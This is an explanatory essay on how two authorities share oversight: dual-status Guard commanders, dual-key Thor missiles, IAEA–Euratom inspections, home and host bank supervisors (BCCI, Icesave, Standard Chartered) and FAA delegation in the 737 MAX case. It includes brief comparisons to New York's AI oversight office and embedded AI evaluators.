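A dual-status commander is an American officer, usually a general, who commands state troops for a governor and federal troops for the president during the same emergency. The job exists because the National Guard belongs to both levels of government. Its members are mostly part-time soldiers who serve their state, but the president can call them into federal service.

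Guard members can be on duty in three ways. On state active duty, the governor commands them and the state pays. Under Title 32 of the US Code, the governor still commands them but the federal government pays. Under Title 10, they are federal soldiers and the president commands them. Guard members under a governor may enforce the law inside the United States, but federal troops, including Guard members under Title 10, generally may not.

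### One officer with two superiors

A National Guard member who enters federal service normally leaves state service until it ends. Since 2003, section 325 of Title 32 of the U.S. Code has allowed an officer to serve in both at once if the president authorises it and the governor consents. The president and governor can agree in advance, and since 2004 the defense secretary has been able to act for the president. Under a related section, a regular Army or Air Force officer can take a temporary commission in a state's Guard.

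The first dual-status commander, Brigadier General Terry Nesbitt of the Georgia National Guard, served at the G-8 summit in June 2004. Smith and Soucy (2020) report in *Dual-status commanders appointed* that he led more than 4,800 troops, about half of them federal. The summit was planned, so both governments had time to prepare.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the next year. Some 70,000 troops went to help, but federal and Guard forces reported to separate commanders and duplicated each other's work, according to DVIDS's *Sandy Response Reaffirms Value of Dual-status Commanders*. The law already allowed a dual-status commander to lead both forces, and the White House proposed one for Louisiana, but Governor Kathleen Blanco refused.

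Some federal officials concluded that the president should take over the Guard in such disasters. Nebraska's governor, Dave Heineman, recalled that many governors preferred a dual-status commander (Soucy, 2012, *Guard's role in disaster response defined more clearly*). After several attempts at legislation failed, the Pentagon and a council of ten governors agreed on a joint plan in 2010.

Congress followed in December 2011 with a law under which a dual-status commander "should be the usual and customary" choice when both kinds of troops support civil authorities (text in a note to the U.S. Code's *Command during joint exercises with Federal troops*, 2018). The law also preserves each side's power to decide how to command its own forces, so either can still refuse such a commander.

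Hurricane Sandy, in October 2012, was the first unplanned emergency in which dual-status commanders led both state and federal troops. Burke and McNeil (2015), in *Toward a Unified Military Response*, studied the response in New York through twenty interviews, two focus groups and the military's own reports. On 4 November, Marines from a ship off the coast landed on Staten Island without the knowledge of Brigadier General Michael Swezey, the dual-status commander. A port official had apparently asked Marine Corps headquarters directly for help. Two days before the landing, the federal command for North America had told units not to wait for paperwork.

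The next day, senior officers resolved the problem by giving Swezey control of the Marines. But some federal commanders admitted they had never heard of dual-status commanders before the storm. Burke and McNeil recommend better training, which seems right, because a law that puts one officer in charge cannot make other units tell him what they are doing. Their evidence comes from a single storm, and partly from what participants remembered more than a year later.

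### The model agreement

The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Agreement* is a template for a governor and the defense secretary to sign. Under it, the commander belongs to two separate chains of command, one federal and one state. The commander may give federal orders only to federal troops and state orders only to state troops, and must make clear which authority each order comes from and record it in writing as soon as possible.

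If an order from either side might break the law or create a conflict of interest, the commander must not carry it out before consulting military lawyers from both sides. If that does not settle the matter, the commander tells both chains of command and asks for guidance.

The agreement has a different rule for orders that are lawful but incompatible. The commander should notify both sides as early as possible, and both must work with the commander to resolve the conflict. Meanwhile, federal troops continue their federal missions and state troops continue their state missions.

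If the two sides cannot agree, the governor or the defense secretary can end the officer's dual status. Ending the whole agreement requires thirty days' notice, but either side can withdraw its consent to a particular commander at any time.

### Two orders for one bridge

Suppose a hurricane leaves one usable bridge into a coastal city. The governor orders the Guard to use every lane until midnight to bring patients out of a failing hospital. The defense secretary orders Army engineers to take pumps into the city by 8 p.m. to save a flooded power station. General Ruiz, a Guard officer with dual status, commands both groups.

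Ruiz cannot use the defense secretary's authority to make the Guard clear a lane, or the governor's authority to turn the engineers around. She notifies both governments at noon. Under the model agreement, she is to continue both missions with separate forces until they agree. That would work if the Guard were evacuating one suburb while the Army pumped out another, but here the engineers would reach a roadblock held by Guard soldiers who are also under Ruiz's command.

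Her main advantage is that she knows both timetables, so she might propose that the pumps cross at 7 p.m., between two groups of ambulances. But she cannot impose this plan, because the agreement does not say whose order takes priority, who decides or how long the two sides may take.

While they argued, Ruiz might come to think that closing the bridge to a federal convoy could be unlawful. She would then have to stop carrying out the governor's order until she had consulted both sides' lawyers, and the pumps might get through before anyone had decided whether the order was lawful. The governor might also have to decide without knowing why the pumps were so urgent, if the power station supplied a secret military site. The agreement encourages both sides to let the commander share mission documents, but Pentagon rules govern classified ones.

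Either government could end Ruiz's dual status. She would then leave federal duty and keep command of the Guard, while another officer took over the engineers. The two officers would still need the same bridge, but their forces would no longer share a commander who knew both plans. The president might be able to call the Guard into federal service, but only if a statute allowed it in those circumstances.

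Both governments have a reason to compromise because they could lose their shared commander, though that reason is weaker for whichever side already controls the bridge. The procedure works best when troops can carry out their missions separately and both governments want to keep the commander. The response to Sandy was a limited test of the procedure, because the Marines' landing resulted from a failure to communicate and both sides were content for Swezey to take control.

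### When a governor refuses consent

Congress has at times limited governors' power to refuse federal training for their Guard members. From 1952, except during a national emergency, the federal government needed a governor's consent to send Guard members on active duty for training. Governors routinely agreed until 1985, when California's governor refused to let 450 members train in Honduras. Maine's governor soon refused a similar mission.

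Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which barred governors from withholding consent to active duty abroad because of its location, purpose, type or schedule. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued after the amendment prevented him from blocking a training mission to Central America. He argued that in peacetime Congress could not override the states' constitutional authority to train their militias.

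The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). Since 1933, everyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined a federal reserve force, the National Guard of the United States. On federal duty, members temporarily lose their state status, so the Army is training its own soldiers and the states' power over militia training does not apply. The Court described members as having a civilian hat, a state militia hat and an army hat, and wearing only one at a time.

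Since the Constitution had never required the governor's veto, Congress could take part of it away. Both sides in the case accepted that a governor could still refuse if a mission would leave the state unable to deal with a local emergency. Perpich considered this power nearly worthless, because at most several hundred of Minnesota's 13,000 Guard members would be away at once.

A dual-status commander is an exception to the one-hat rule, because the officer holds state and federal status at the same time. Congress may also find it harder to remove the requirement for the governor's consent. *Perpich* concerned troops who had left state service, but a dual-status commander also leads troops who remain in it. The Constitution reserves the appointment of militia officers to the states, so Congress probably could not force a governor to accept a federally chosen commander for those troops.

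### Oklahoma's vaccine dispute

In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered all service members, including the National Guard, to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, objected that he was commander in chief of the state's National Guard. In November the Oklahoma Guard's head, Brigadier General Thomas Mancino, told his troops that units under state command would not enforce Austin's order.

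Ordinary Guard members could obey both men by getting vaccinated, because Stitt had made the vaccine optional rather than forbidding it. Mancino could not obey both, because the Pentagon expected commanders to enforce the requirement and his governor had told him not to. He followed the governor, arguing that Title 32 put him under state command. He told Army Times that he would comply if Congress changed the law. According to The Hill's *Federal judge rejects Oklahoma’s bid to block National Guard vaccine mandate*, he seemed to accept that Stitt could not protect members from the requirement once they entered federal service.

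Austin threatened to withhold pay and bar unvaccinated members from training. But the Pentagon relied on local commanders to report who had refused the vaccine, and Oklahoma's commanders had orders not to enforce the mandate. Army Times described several alternatives, including auditing medical records, cutting the state's Guard funding, and waiting until members entered federal service. The threat to withhold pay still led Mancino to tell unvaccinated members of the Air National Guard to stay home from weekend training so that they would not risk working unpaid.

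Stitt and other state plaintiffs asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma to block the requirement. On 28 December 2021, the court refused and called their claims "without merit" (*Oklahoma v. Biden*, 2021). KGOU (2021) reported the judge's view that Guard members had lacked well-informed leadership at the top. The ruling strengthened the federal government's legal position, but Mancino still declined to enforce the order in January 2022.

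Texas did better in a similar case. In June 2023, the federal appeals court for Texas held that the federal government could require Guard members to be vaccinated, but that only the state could punish those who refused while outside federal service, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden Lacks Power to Punish Unvaccinated National Guard Members* (2023) explains. The Pentagon could therefore set a rule for troops under a governor's command, but would have to rely on the governor to enforce it.

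By then the requirement had already ended. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the appeals court that the defense secretary had rescinded it on 10 January at Congress's direction. The government did not ask the full appeals court to rehear the Texas case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abbott v. Biden*. The appeals court's ruling does not bind courts in Oklahoma, which is in a different federal circuit, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

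After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, asked to share a dual-status commander with the federal government, and the defense secretary agreed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Harvey Tests Post-Katrina Military Response Reforms*. The two governments wanted the same thing in Houston, but in the later vaccine dispute they disagreed about the policy itself and had no agreement that required them to involve their commanders in finding a solution.

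### Two keys for one missile

A dual-status commander can carry out either government's orders using that government's troops. Britain and the United States designed the controls on Thor missiles so that neither country could use them to launch a nuclear strike without the other.

Thor was an American missile that could reach the Soviet Union from Britain. From the late 1950s until 1963, the Royal Air Force operated sixty of these missiles at bases in eastern England. The United States kept ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads, as American law required. Under an agreement signed in February 1958, the two governments had to decide jointly on any launch.

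The controls at each site reflected this agreement. A British officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. Either government could prevent a nuclear strike by having its officer leave his key unturned, so the two governments did not need a procedure for settling a disagreement over whether to strike.

Requiring both governments' consent makes sense when an unauthorised act would be much worse than a delay. It would work badly for Ruiz's bridge, because neither the ambulances nor the pumps could cross during the dispute. Delay was dangerous even for Thor. The missiles stood above ground and took about fifteen minutes to prepare, so a surprise attack might have destroyed them while the two governments were still talking. Each additional government with a key would have made agreement harder.

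The two keys controlled only the firing of the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, British crews brought nearly all the Thors to readiness without a joint decision to fire. An adversary could have mistaken these preparations for the start of an attack, and the second key did nothing to prevent that. The British key also did not restrict American nuclear weapons elsewhere.

Britain had less control over American cruise missiles, which arrived at Greenham Common in 1983. The two governments had a long-standing understanding that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. Margaret Thatcher's government relied on that understanding and declined to buy the missiles, although buying them would have given it a key. British officers would have had no switch to stop a launch if the United States had broken the understanding.

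Dual-key control depends on each officer receiving orders from his own government and keeping the other from using both keys. It also requires a single, identifiable act that cannot happen without both keys. Two governments accepted this arrangement for the Thor missile for several years, but nobody ever fired a Thor in war, so we don't know how well it would have worked under attack.

### Two inspectorates in one plant

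Two international bodies inspect nuclear fuel plants in Germany. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, checks that companies use nuclear material for the purposes they have declared. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them.

The work of the IAEA and Euratom overlaps because both need to know how much material is in the plant. In the 1960s and 1970s, some governments outside Europe worried that relying on Euratom would let Europeans inspect themselves. European governments saw little point in having a second organisation repeat Euratom's work. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings and make some measurements of its own.

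The two organisations still duplicated much work. In 1992 they adopted the New Partnership Approach, under which one inspector would do any job that did not need two. They would share cameras, seals, laboratory analysis and training, but each organisation would continue to reach its own conclusions.

Suppose inspectors visit the German plant to check a hundred containers of uranium. A Euratom inspector weighs a sample of them while an IAEA inspector examines the seals. Both organisations receive all the measurements and compare them with the plant's records. Euratom attributes a small shortfall to measurement error, but the IAEA isn't satisfied.

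The IAEA can ask for more information or access. If it still cannot verify that nobody has diverted the material, it can report this to its Board of Governors, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council. Euratom's conclusion does not prevent any of these steps. If Euratom later finds that the company broke its rules, the European Commission can impose penalties ranging from a warning to withdrawal of the company's nuclear material.

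The IAEA and Euratom each keep their authority when the other does the work, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives up its authority when a state takes over under the Agreement State programme. Each organisation gets evidence with less work, and the plant's staff spend less time on repeated measurements. The two can also disagree without giving the company contradictory instructions, because one can accept the plant's accounts while the other continues to investigate.

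When two organisations share equipment, a failed camera or a tampered scale may leave both relying on the same bad data, a risk that separate inspections would reduce. Each organisation therefore needs access to the original measurements, a way to check the equipment, and enough expertise to analyse the results itself. An organisation that received only the other's report would have little basis for an independent conclusion.

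## Home and host supervisors in banking

When a bank opens in another country, the authorities there usually rely on its home supervisor to judge whether the whole bank is sound. The rules for this grew out of the failure of Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign currency. German authorities closed it in June 1974, while some of its counterparties were still waiting for dollars it owed them. Until then, supervisors in different countries had little contact with each other, according to the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities*. The central banks of the main industrial countries set up a committee of supervisors, which first met in Basel in February 1975.

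By September the committee had agreed on the guidelines now known as the Basel Concordat, but it did not publish them until 1981. In the text, reproduced in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), the committee aimed to ensure that no foreign banking establishment escaped supervision. It admitted that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every case.

### Branches and subsidiaries

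The division of work depends mainly on a foreign office's legal form. A branch is part of the foreign bank, so if the bank fails, the branch fails too. A subsidiary is a separate company, owned by the foreign bank but incorporated in the host country. It can keep operating after the bank fails if it has enough money of its own.

Supervisors check a bank's solvency (whether its assets are worth more than its debts) and its liquidity (whether it can pay those debts when they fall due). The table shows who had main responsibility for each.

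| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency, 1975 | Home supervisor | Host supervisor |
| Solvency, 1983 | Home supervisor | Both jointly |
| Liquidity, 1975 and 1983 | Host supervisor | Host supervisor |

The change in 1983 came from a new principle, consolidated supervision. Under the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), the home supervisor has to assess a banking group's worldwide business as a whole. Otherwise a bank could use a foreign subsidiary to take risks that its home supervisor would not have allowed.

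The collapse of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 had exposed another gap. Its Luxembourg affiliate was a holding company, not a bank, so Luxembourg did not supervise it, and Italy refused to cover its debts. The 1983 text told home supervisors to make sure that somebody supervised such companies, or to stop banks from using them. It also advised host countries to discourage or forbid foreign banks that lacked adequate supervision at home.

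None of this was law. Bank secrecy rules could still prevent a home supervisor from seeing a foreign office's figures, and the committee deliberately did not say who would rescue a failing bank.

### How BCCI avoided a home supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, eventually operated in 69 countries and had assets of about $20 billion. Three Federal Reserve officials described its structure to Congress in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI* (Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, 1991). A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Luxembourg did not supervise holding companies.

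BCCI's managers worked in London, and for years its two main banks had different auditors. Anyone checking whether the group could repay its depositors had to combine figures from several places. Luxembourg had no right to obtain the London records, and 98 percent of the group's business was outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman Islands barely supervised BCCI. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, treated BCCI as a foreign bank and left Luxembourg to lead its supervision.

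In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, so that the Bank of England could take over as lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, a Bank director, later told a parliamentary committee: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December, Bank examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices. One concluded that these were its real headquarters, and proposed offering BCCI a better British licence if it moved its headquarters elsewhere. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the scandal, quotes his memorandum.

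Luxembourg then pressed for a supervisory college, a standing group of supervisors who share information about one bank. Its first members were Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. The college first met in April 1988 and discussed BCCI's enormous loans to a few borrowers, but did not ask for a plan to reduce them. A year later the auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not paying interest, and again the supervisors did not demand specific action. By then they knew enough to be alarmed, so the fragmented structure no longer fully explains their failure to act. No member had accepted responsibility for the whole bank.

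In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England supported a rescue by BCCI's main shareholder, the government of Abu Dhabi, and kept the problem secret to prevent a run by depositors. According to *The Regulators*, the Bank of England also withheld information the Federal Reserve had requested about loans secured on shares in First American, a Washington banking group that BCCI secretly controlled. This delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The Federal Reserve eventually learned of the loans from the Manhattan district attorney, a local prosecutor.

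A further audit in June 1991 found large-scale fraud, and supervisors in several countries seized the bank on 5 July. By the end of the month, 44 countries had closed its offices.

The Senate report said the Bank of England had "inadvertently" become party to a cover-up. A British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham found no cover-up or bad faith, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1992). Bingham had the Bank's own papers, so his view of its motives probably deserves more weight. But he too concluded that the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long. He also wanted governments to outlaw group structures that hide how a bank does business.

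### The 1992 minimum standards

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned parts of the Concordat into four requirements that its members expected of each other:

- A capable home supervisor oversees the worldwide business of every international bank.
- The home and host supervisors both consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
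- The home supervisor can collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A host country that finds any of these missing can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The committee also addressed the way Britain and Luxembourg had each expected the other to take the lead. Before consenting to a new office, both supervisors must consider whether the Concordat's usual division of work suits the bank. A supervisor that thinks it doesn't must start talks about who should lead. If it does nothing, the others can assume it has accepted its usual share.

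Under these standards, Britain would have had good grounds to refuse BCCI, because Luxembourg could not supervise the group as a whole. But a host could still accept a bank whose home supervisor was only "actively working" towards the standards, or admit a poorly supervised bank and supervise its local offices itself. The committee also left information-sharing mostly to case-by-case arrangements. *Basle Committee minimum standards*, a 1992 law review article, argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation. Coordination between countries remained "purely voluntary", according to *International Banking*, a report by Congress's audit office.

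National and European laws made some of these ideas binding. A 1991 American act barred new foreign banks that lacked consolidated supervision at home. In 1995 the EU required a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, which would have prevented BCCI from being chartered in Luxembourg and managed from London.

### What a supervisory college can decide

Supervisory colleges became common for large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The home supervisor normally sets up the college, chairs it and plans joint work, as the Bundesbank (2009) explains for the EU. Members compare risk assessments and agree on whom to call in an emergency. A college usually has no legal powers, so each supervisor has to use its own country's law to act on what it learns.

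Suppose a Swedish bank owns a subsidiary in Poland. The Swedish supervisor reports to the college that the group is lending too much against property, and the Polish supervisor reports that the subsidiary's borrowers are falling behind on their loans. Under EU rules, the two supervisors have four months to agree on how much capital the group and the subsidiary need. If they can't, the Swedish supervisor decides for the group and the Polish one for the subsidiary. Either can first ask the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, to settle the dispute.

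EU law goes further on the internal models that banks use to calculate risk. If the supervisors cannot agree on a group's application to use one, the home supervisor decides and the others must apply its decision. This transfers power to the home supervisor, but it required legislation in every member state. Outside such arrangements, a college can do little about a supervisor who is unwilling to act, although it helps those who are willing.

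### Icesave

Iceland's Landsbanki began offering internet savings accounts under the name Icesave through branches in Britain in 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much of EU market law to a few neighbours, so its banks could open branches across the area under Icelandic supervision. British and Dutch supervisors had some responsibility for the branches' liquidity but none for Landsbanki's solvency.

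During 2008 the British supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, pressed Landsbanki to move its Icesave accounts into a British subsidiary. Landsbanki had not completed the move when it collapsed on 7 October. About 340,000 savers in Britain and the Netherlands, more than the population of Iceland, had some €6.7 billion in Icesave.

Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new state-owned bank and left foreign deposits in the old one. Iceland's deposit guarantee fund could not cover the foreign deposits, so Britain repaid its retail savers in full, at a cost of about £4.5 billion, and the Netherlands repaid Dutch savers up to €100,000 each. The two governments then asked Iceland for the minimum guarantee of about €20,000 per saver, a total of roughly €4 billion, or around two-fifths of Iceland's annual output.

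On 8 October 2008 the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The act also covers foreign conduct that harms the British economy, so the Treasury did not need to allege terrorism. But many Icelanders were furious to see the bank on an official sanctions list with al-Qaeda. The order protected some assets for British creditors but damaged cooperation with the bank's home government. Britain lifted it in June 2009.

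Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. The body that enforces European Economic Area law in Iceland then took the country to the EFTA Court. On 28 January 2013 the court ruled for Iceland, holding that the law required a state to set up a guarantee scheme but not to pay if the scheme ran out of money in a general banking crisis. It also found that Iceland had not broken the deposit-guarantee rules by treating domestic savers differently, because Iceland had protected those savers by moving their accounts rather than through the guarantee scheme.

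Sales of Landsbanki's assets covered the savers' claims, but the last payment came only in January 2016. Britain and the Netherlands had carried the risk for more than seven years because they could not leave their own savers unpaid.

Landsbanki also owned a British subsidiary, Heritable. Heritable failed too, but Britain had legal control of it and could transfer its savings accounts to another bank immediately. British supervisors later became stricter about foreign branches with many ordinary savers. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank turned its growing British branch into a subsidiary. When the American parent failed in March 2023, the Bank of England sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and no depositor lost money.

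### State and federal supervisors in the United States

American banks can choose their supervisors at home by choosing a federal or state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, charters and supervises national banks. Each state supervises the banks it charters, together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State and federal examiners often take turns inspecting smaller state banks. The Federal Reserve also supervises the companies that own banks.

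A bank that dislikes its supervisor can change its charter. Supporters think this protects banks from arbitrary officials and lets states experiment. Critics worry that supervisors will be lenient to avoid losing bank fees, which pay for much of their work. Federal deposit insurance limits this risk, because every insured bank has a federal supervisor whichever charter it chooses.

Owners may also exploit the gaps between supervisors. John Heimann, a former head of the OCC, told the Senate inquiry that some owners of both state and national banks had moved assets between them before inspections. The agencies stopped this by coordinating their examinations. But in 1985 the FDIC let a man who was secretly acting for BCCI buy a California bank, without consulting the Federal Reserve or the OCC about their earlier dealings with him.

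State supervisors licensed BCCI's own American offices, and the Federal Reserve had a secondary role. Together they restricted these offices and closed most of them before the bank collapsed. Corrigan and colleagues, who were defending their own agency's record, report that the remaining offices owed outsiders only about $17 million at the end of July 1991. This is some evidence that a host country can protect itself from a bank that nobody supervises properly at home.

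States have less power over national banks, because federal law reserves routine inspection to the OCC. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed New York's attorney general to sue national banks for breaking valid state laws on fair lending, but not to demand their records on his own authority, as a supervisor would. A state that has lost the power to inspect a company can therefore still sue it.

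### New York's action against Standard Chartered

On 6 August 2012 New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding about 60,000 transactions for Iranian customers, worth at least $250 billion. The department was less than a year old. Its head, Benjamin Lawsky, said the bank had removed Iranian names from payment messages, and ordered it to explain by 15 August why it should keep its New York licence. Without the licence, Standard Chartered would have lost its own branch for handling dollar payments.

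The department could not enforce the sanctions on Iran, which are federal law, so it relied on state law and accused the bank of keeping false records and misleading state examiners. Standard Chartered replied that more than 99.9 percent of the Iranian payments had complied with an exemption in the sanctions rules, and that the rest totaled less than $14 million.

The bank settled on 14 August for $340 million. It accepted that the conduct involved transactions of at least $250 billion, and agreed to have an outside monitor for two years and state examiners in its New York branch. In December, federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney reached their own settlements for another $327 million.

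Federal agencies had been investigating for more than two years and reportedly had little warning of Lawsky's order. Standard Chartered's shares fell about 16 percent the next day, before anyone had tested the allegations. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, asked American authorities to work together and avoid public statements until they had finished investigating. There was also a risk that a state would, in effect, set the penalty for breaches of national foreign policy.

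New York's defenders answered that the bank had already reported problems to federal and state authorities in 2010, and that Lawsky got a result in eight days. He also had a separate interest in the case, because a supervisor cannot do its job with false records. Later events partly supported him. In 2014 New York's monitor found serious gaps in the bank's checks for suspicious payments, and the bank paid the state another $300 million. In 2019 the bank paid American and British authorities $1.1 billion over further sanctions breaches and weak controls.

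The case is good evidence that a second authority can force action when the first is slow. It is weaker evidence that the state's account was right, because the threat to its licence put the bank under great pressure to settle. Lawsky could probably have given the federal agencies proper warning and kept his ability to act alone.

New York has now put the AI office created by the RAISE Act in the same department. This has some practical advantages, because the department already examines complex companies, handles confidential records and, under its own cybersecurity rules, receives incident reports within 72 hours, the same limit that the RAISE Act sets. But its staff know banks and insurers better than AI models, and the office will have no comparable licence that it can threaten to revoke. The attorney general, not the department, will seek penalties from developers. An AI developer therefore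 has less reason to fear a repeat of August 2012 than the office's placement in the department might suggest.

### What made shared supervision workable

Bank supervisors can use each other's work partly because they measure similar things. Insured American banks file standard financial reports every quarter, regardless of who chartered them. The Basel Committee has set common minimum capital ratios since 1988, so a Polish supervisor reading a Swedish report knows roughly what a capital ratio means. AI evaluators have no equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is, and two laboratories can test for the same ability in ways that are hard to compare.

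Large American banks also have resident examiners, government staff who work there permanently and have a right to see records. AI developers' embedded evaluators share some of the advantages of daily contact, but their access depends on a contract. Working on site doesn't guarantee that examiners will act. In 2010, the OCC knew of hundreds of internal complaints at Wells Fargo, whose employees opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The OCC's own review in 2017 found no record that examiners had properly followed up on the complaints.

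Supervisors need legal gateways, rules that let them share confidential information with each other and require the recipient to protect it. In the BCCI case, secrecy laws helped keep the Federal Reserve uninformed. After the Bingham report, the British government promised to seek changes to European confidentiality rules that obstructed such exchanges.

American law now lets a bank give a legally privileged document, such as its lawyers' advice on a suspected fraud, to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. A similar rule would let an AI developer explain an incident to a regulator without having to give the same analysis to people suing the company. The developer would still have reason to worry about talking to a group whose vice chair also runs the FTC, because the bank rule does not stop the agency that receives a document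 from using it against the bank.

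## Aircraft certification and company staff who act for the regulator

Aircraft regulators routinely accept another country's judgement that a whole design is safe, whereas bank supervisors accept only parts of each other's work. An airliner takes years to test, and few countries have enough engineers to repeat the work on every foreign model. The legal basis is the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty that nearly every country has joined. The treaty leaves each country complete sovereignty over its airspace, so a government that distrusts an aircraft can keep it out.

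### The states of design, registry and operation

If a Mexican airline leases an American-designed airliner from an Irish company that keeps it on the Irish register, three governments share responsibility for its safety.

| Role | What gives a country this role | Main duties | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of design | Authority over the company responsible for the design | Approving the design; telling other countries about defects and repairs | United States |
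| State of registry | The aircraft is on its register | Certifying the individual aircraft; licensing its crew or accepting their foreign licences | Ireland |
| State of the operator | The airline has its main place of business there | Certifying the airline; overseeing its flights and training | Mexico |

A type certificate approves a design, and a certificate of airworthiness covers one aircraft built to that design. Under the Convention, Mexico and every other member must recognise a certificate of airworthiness that Ireland issues if Irish requirements meet the international minimum.

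The Convention does not oblige Ireland to accept the American type certificate when it registers the aircraft. An importing authority usually validates the foreign certificate by reviewing part of the design work and then issuing its own approval. Agreements such as the one between the United States and the EU let the importing authority concentrate on new or unusual features and rely on the state of design for the rest.

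Leasing can leave Irish officials responsible for an aircraft that never visits Ireland. *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017), published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calls this "split oversight responsibility". Article 83 bis of the Convention lets the state of registry transfer, by agreement, certain duties to the state of the operator concerning flight rules, radio equipment, certificates of airworthiness and crew licences. Governments adopted the article in 1980, but it took until 1997 for enough of them to ratify it, according to AviationPros' *Article 83 bis*.

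Under Article 83 bis, if Ireland transfers responsibility for an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness to Mexico, Ireland is no longer responsible for it. French inspectors who find a problem with the certificate then contact Mexico, provided that France has ratified the article and received notice of the transfer. Ireland keeps every duty the transfer agreement leaves out. The United States still has to report design defects, because Article 83 bis covers only the duties of the state of registry.

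### Who appoints and pays the staff who sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but company employees do much of the checking. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual company engineers, who reported directly to its specialists. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a whole company instead, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Boeing employees who do this work are called unit members.

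Suppose a Boeing engineer designs a bracket and prepares evidence that it is strong enough. A unit member, who also works for Boeing, checks the evidence against the rule and signs a finding that the bracket complies. Within the limits of the delegation, that signature counts as the FAA's. Embedded evaluators at AI developers lack this legal power.

Boeing selects the unit members and pays them. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* explains that they represent the FAA when they make a finding and must act independently of Boeing. The company must give them enough authority and keep other duties from interfering with this work. An FAA office audits the unit and decides which findings to reserve for the FAA's own engineers. But a unit member who rejects a design may delay a product that Boeing's profits depend on,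 and Boeing also decides whether to promote her.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

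The FAA invited nine foreign authorities and NASA to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess Boeing's work on it. Boeing first designed the software for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, but did not add the change to its certification plans. Its descriptions of MCAS were spread over several documents. The summary of possible failures reached the FAA too late for the agency to influence the design.

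At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, and delegated more as work went on. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated those too. The review team believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Some imbalance is expected, because delegation is meant to use the company's staff in place of the regulator's. The review team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough FAA oversight. The transfer of the MCAS documents is stronger evidence of failure than the staffing gap, because the FAA gave up its own check on a system it did not understand.

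The team also found signs of undue pressure on unit members. Boeing's procedures required members to try to resolve a difficulty inside the company before involving FAA experts, and to submit a summary of any conversation they had with the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

Delegation was not the only problem. A group of the FAA's own staff decided how much training pilots needed, and it did not fully know about MCAS because Boeing left the system out of the pilots' operating manual. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

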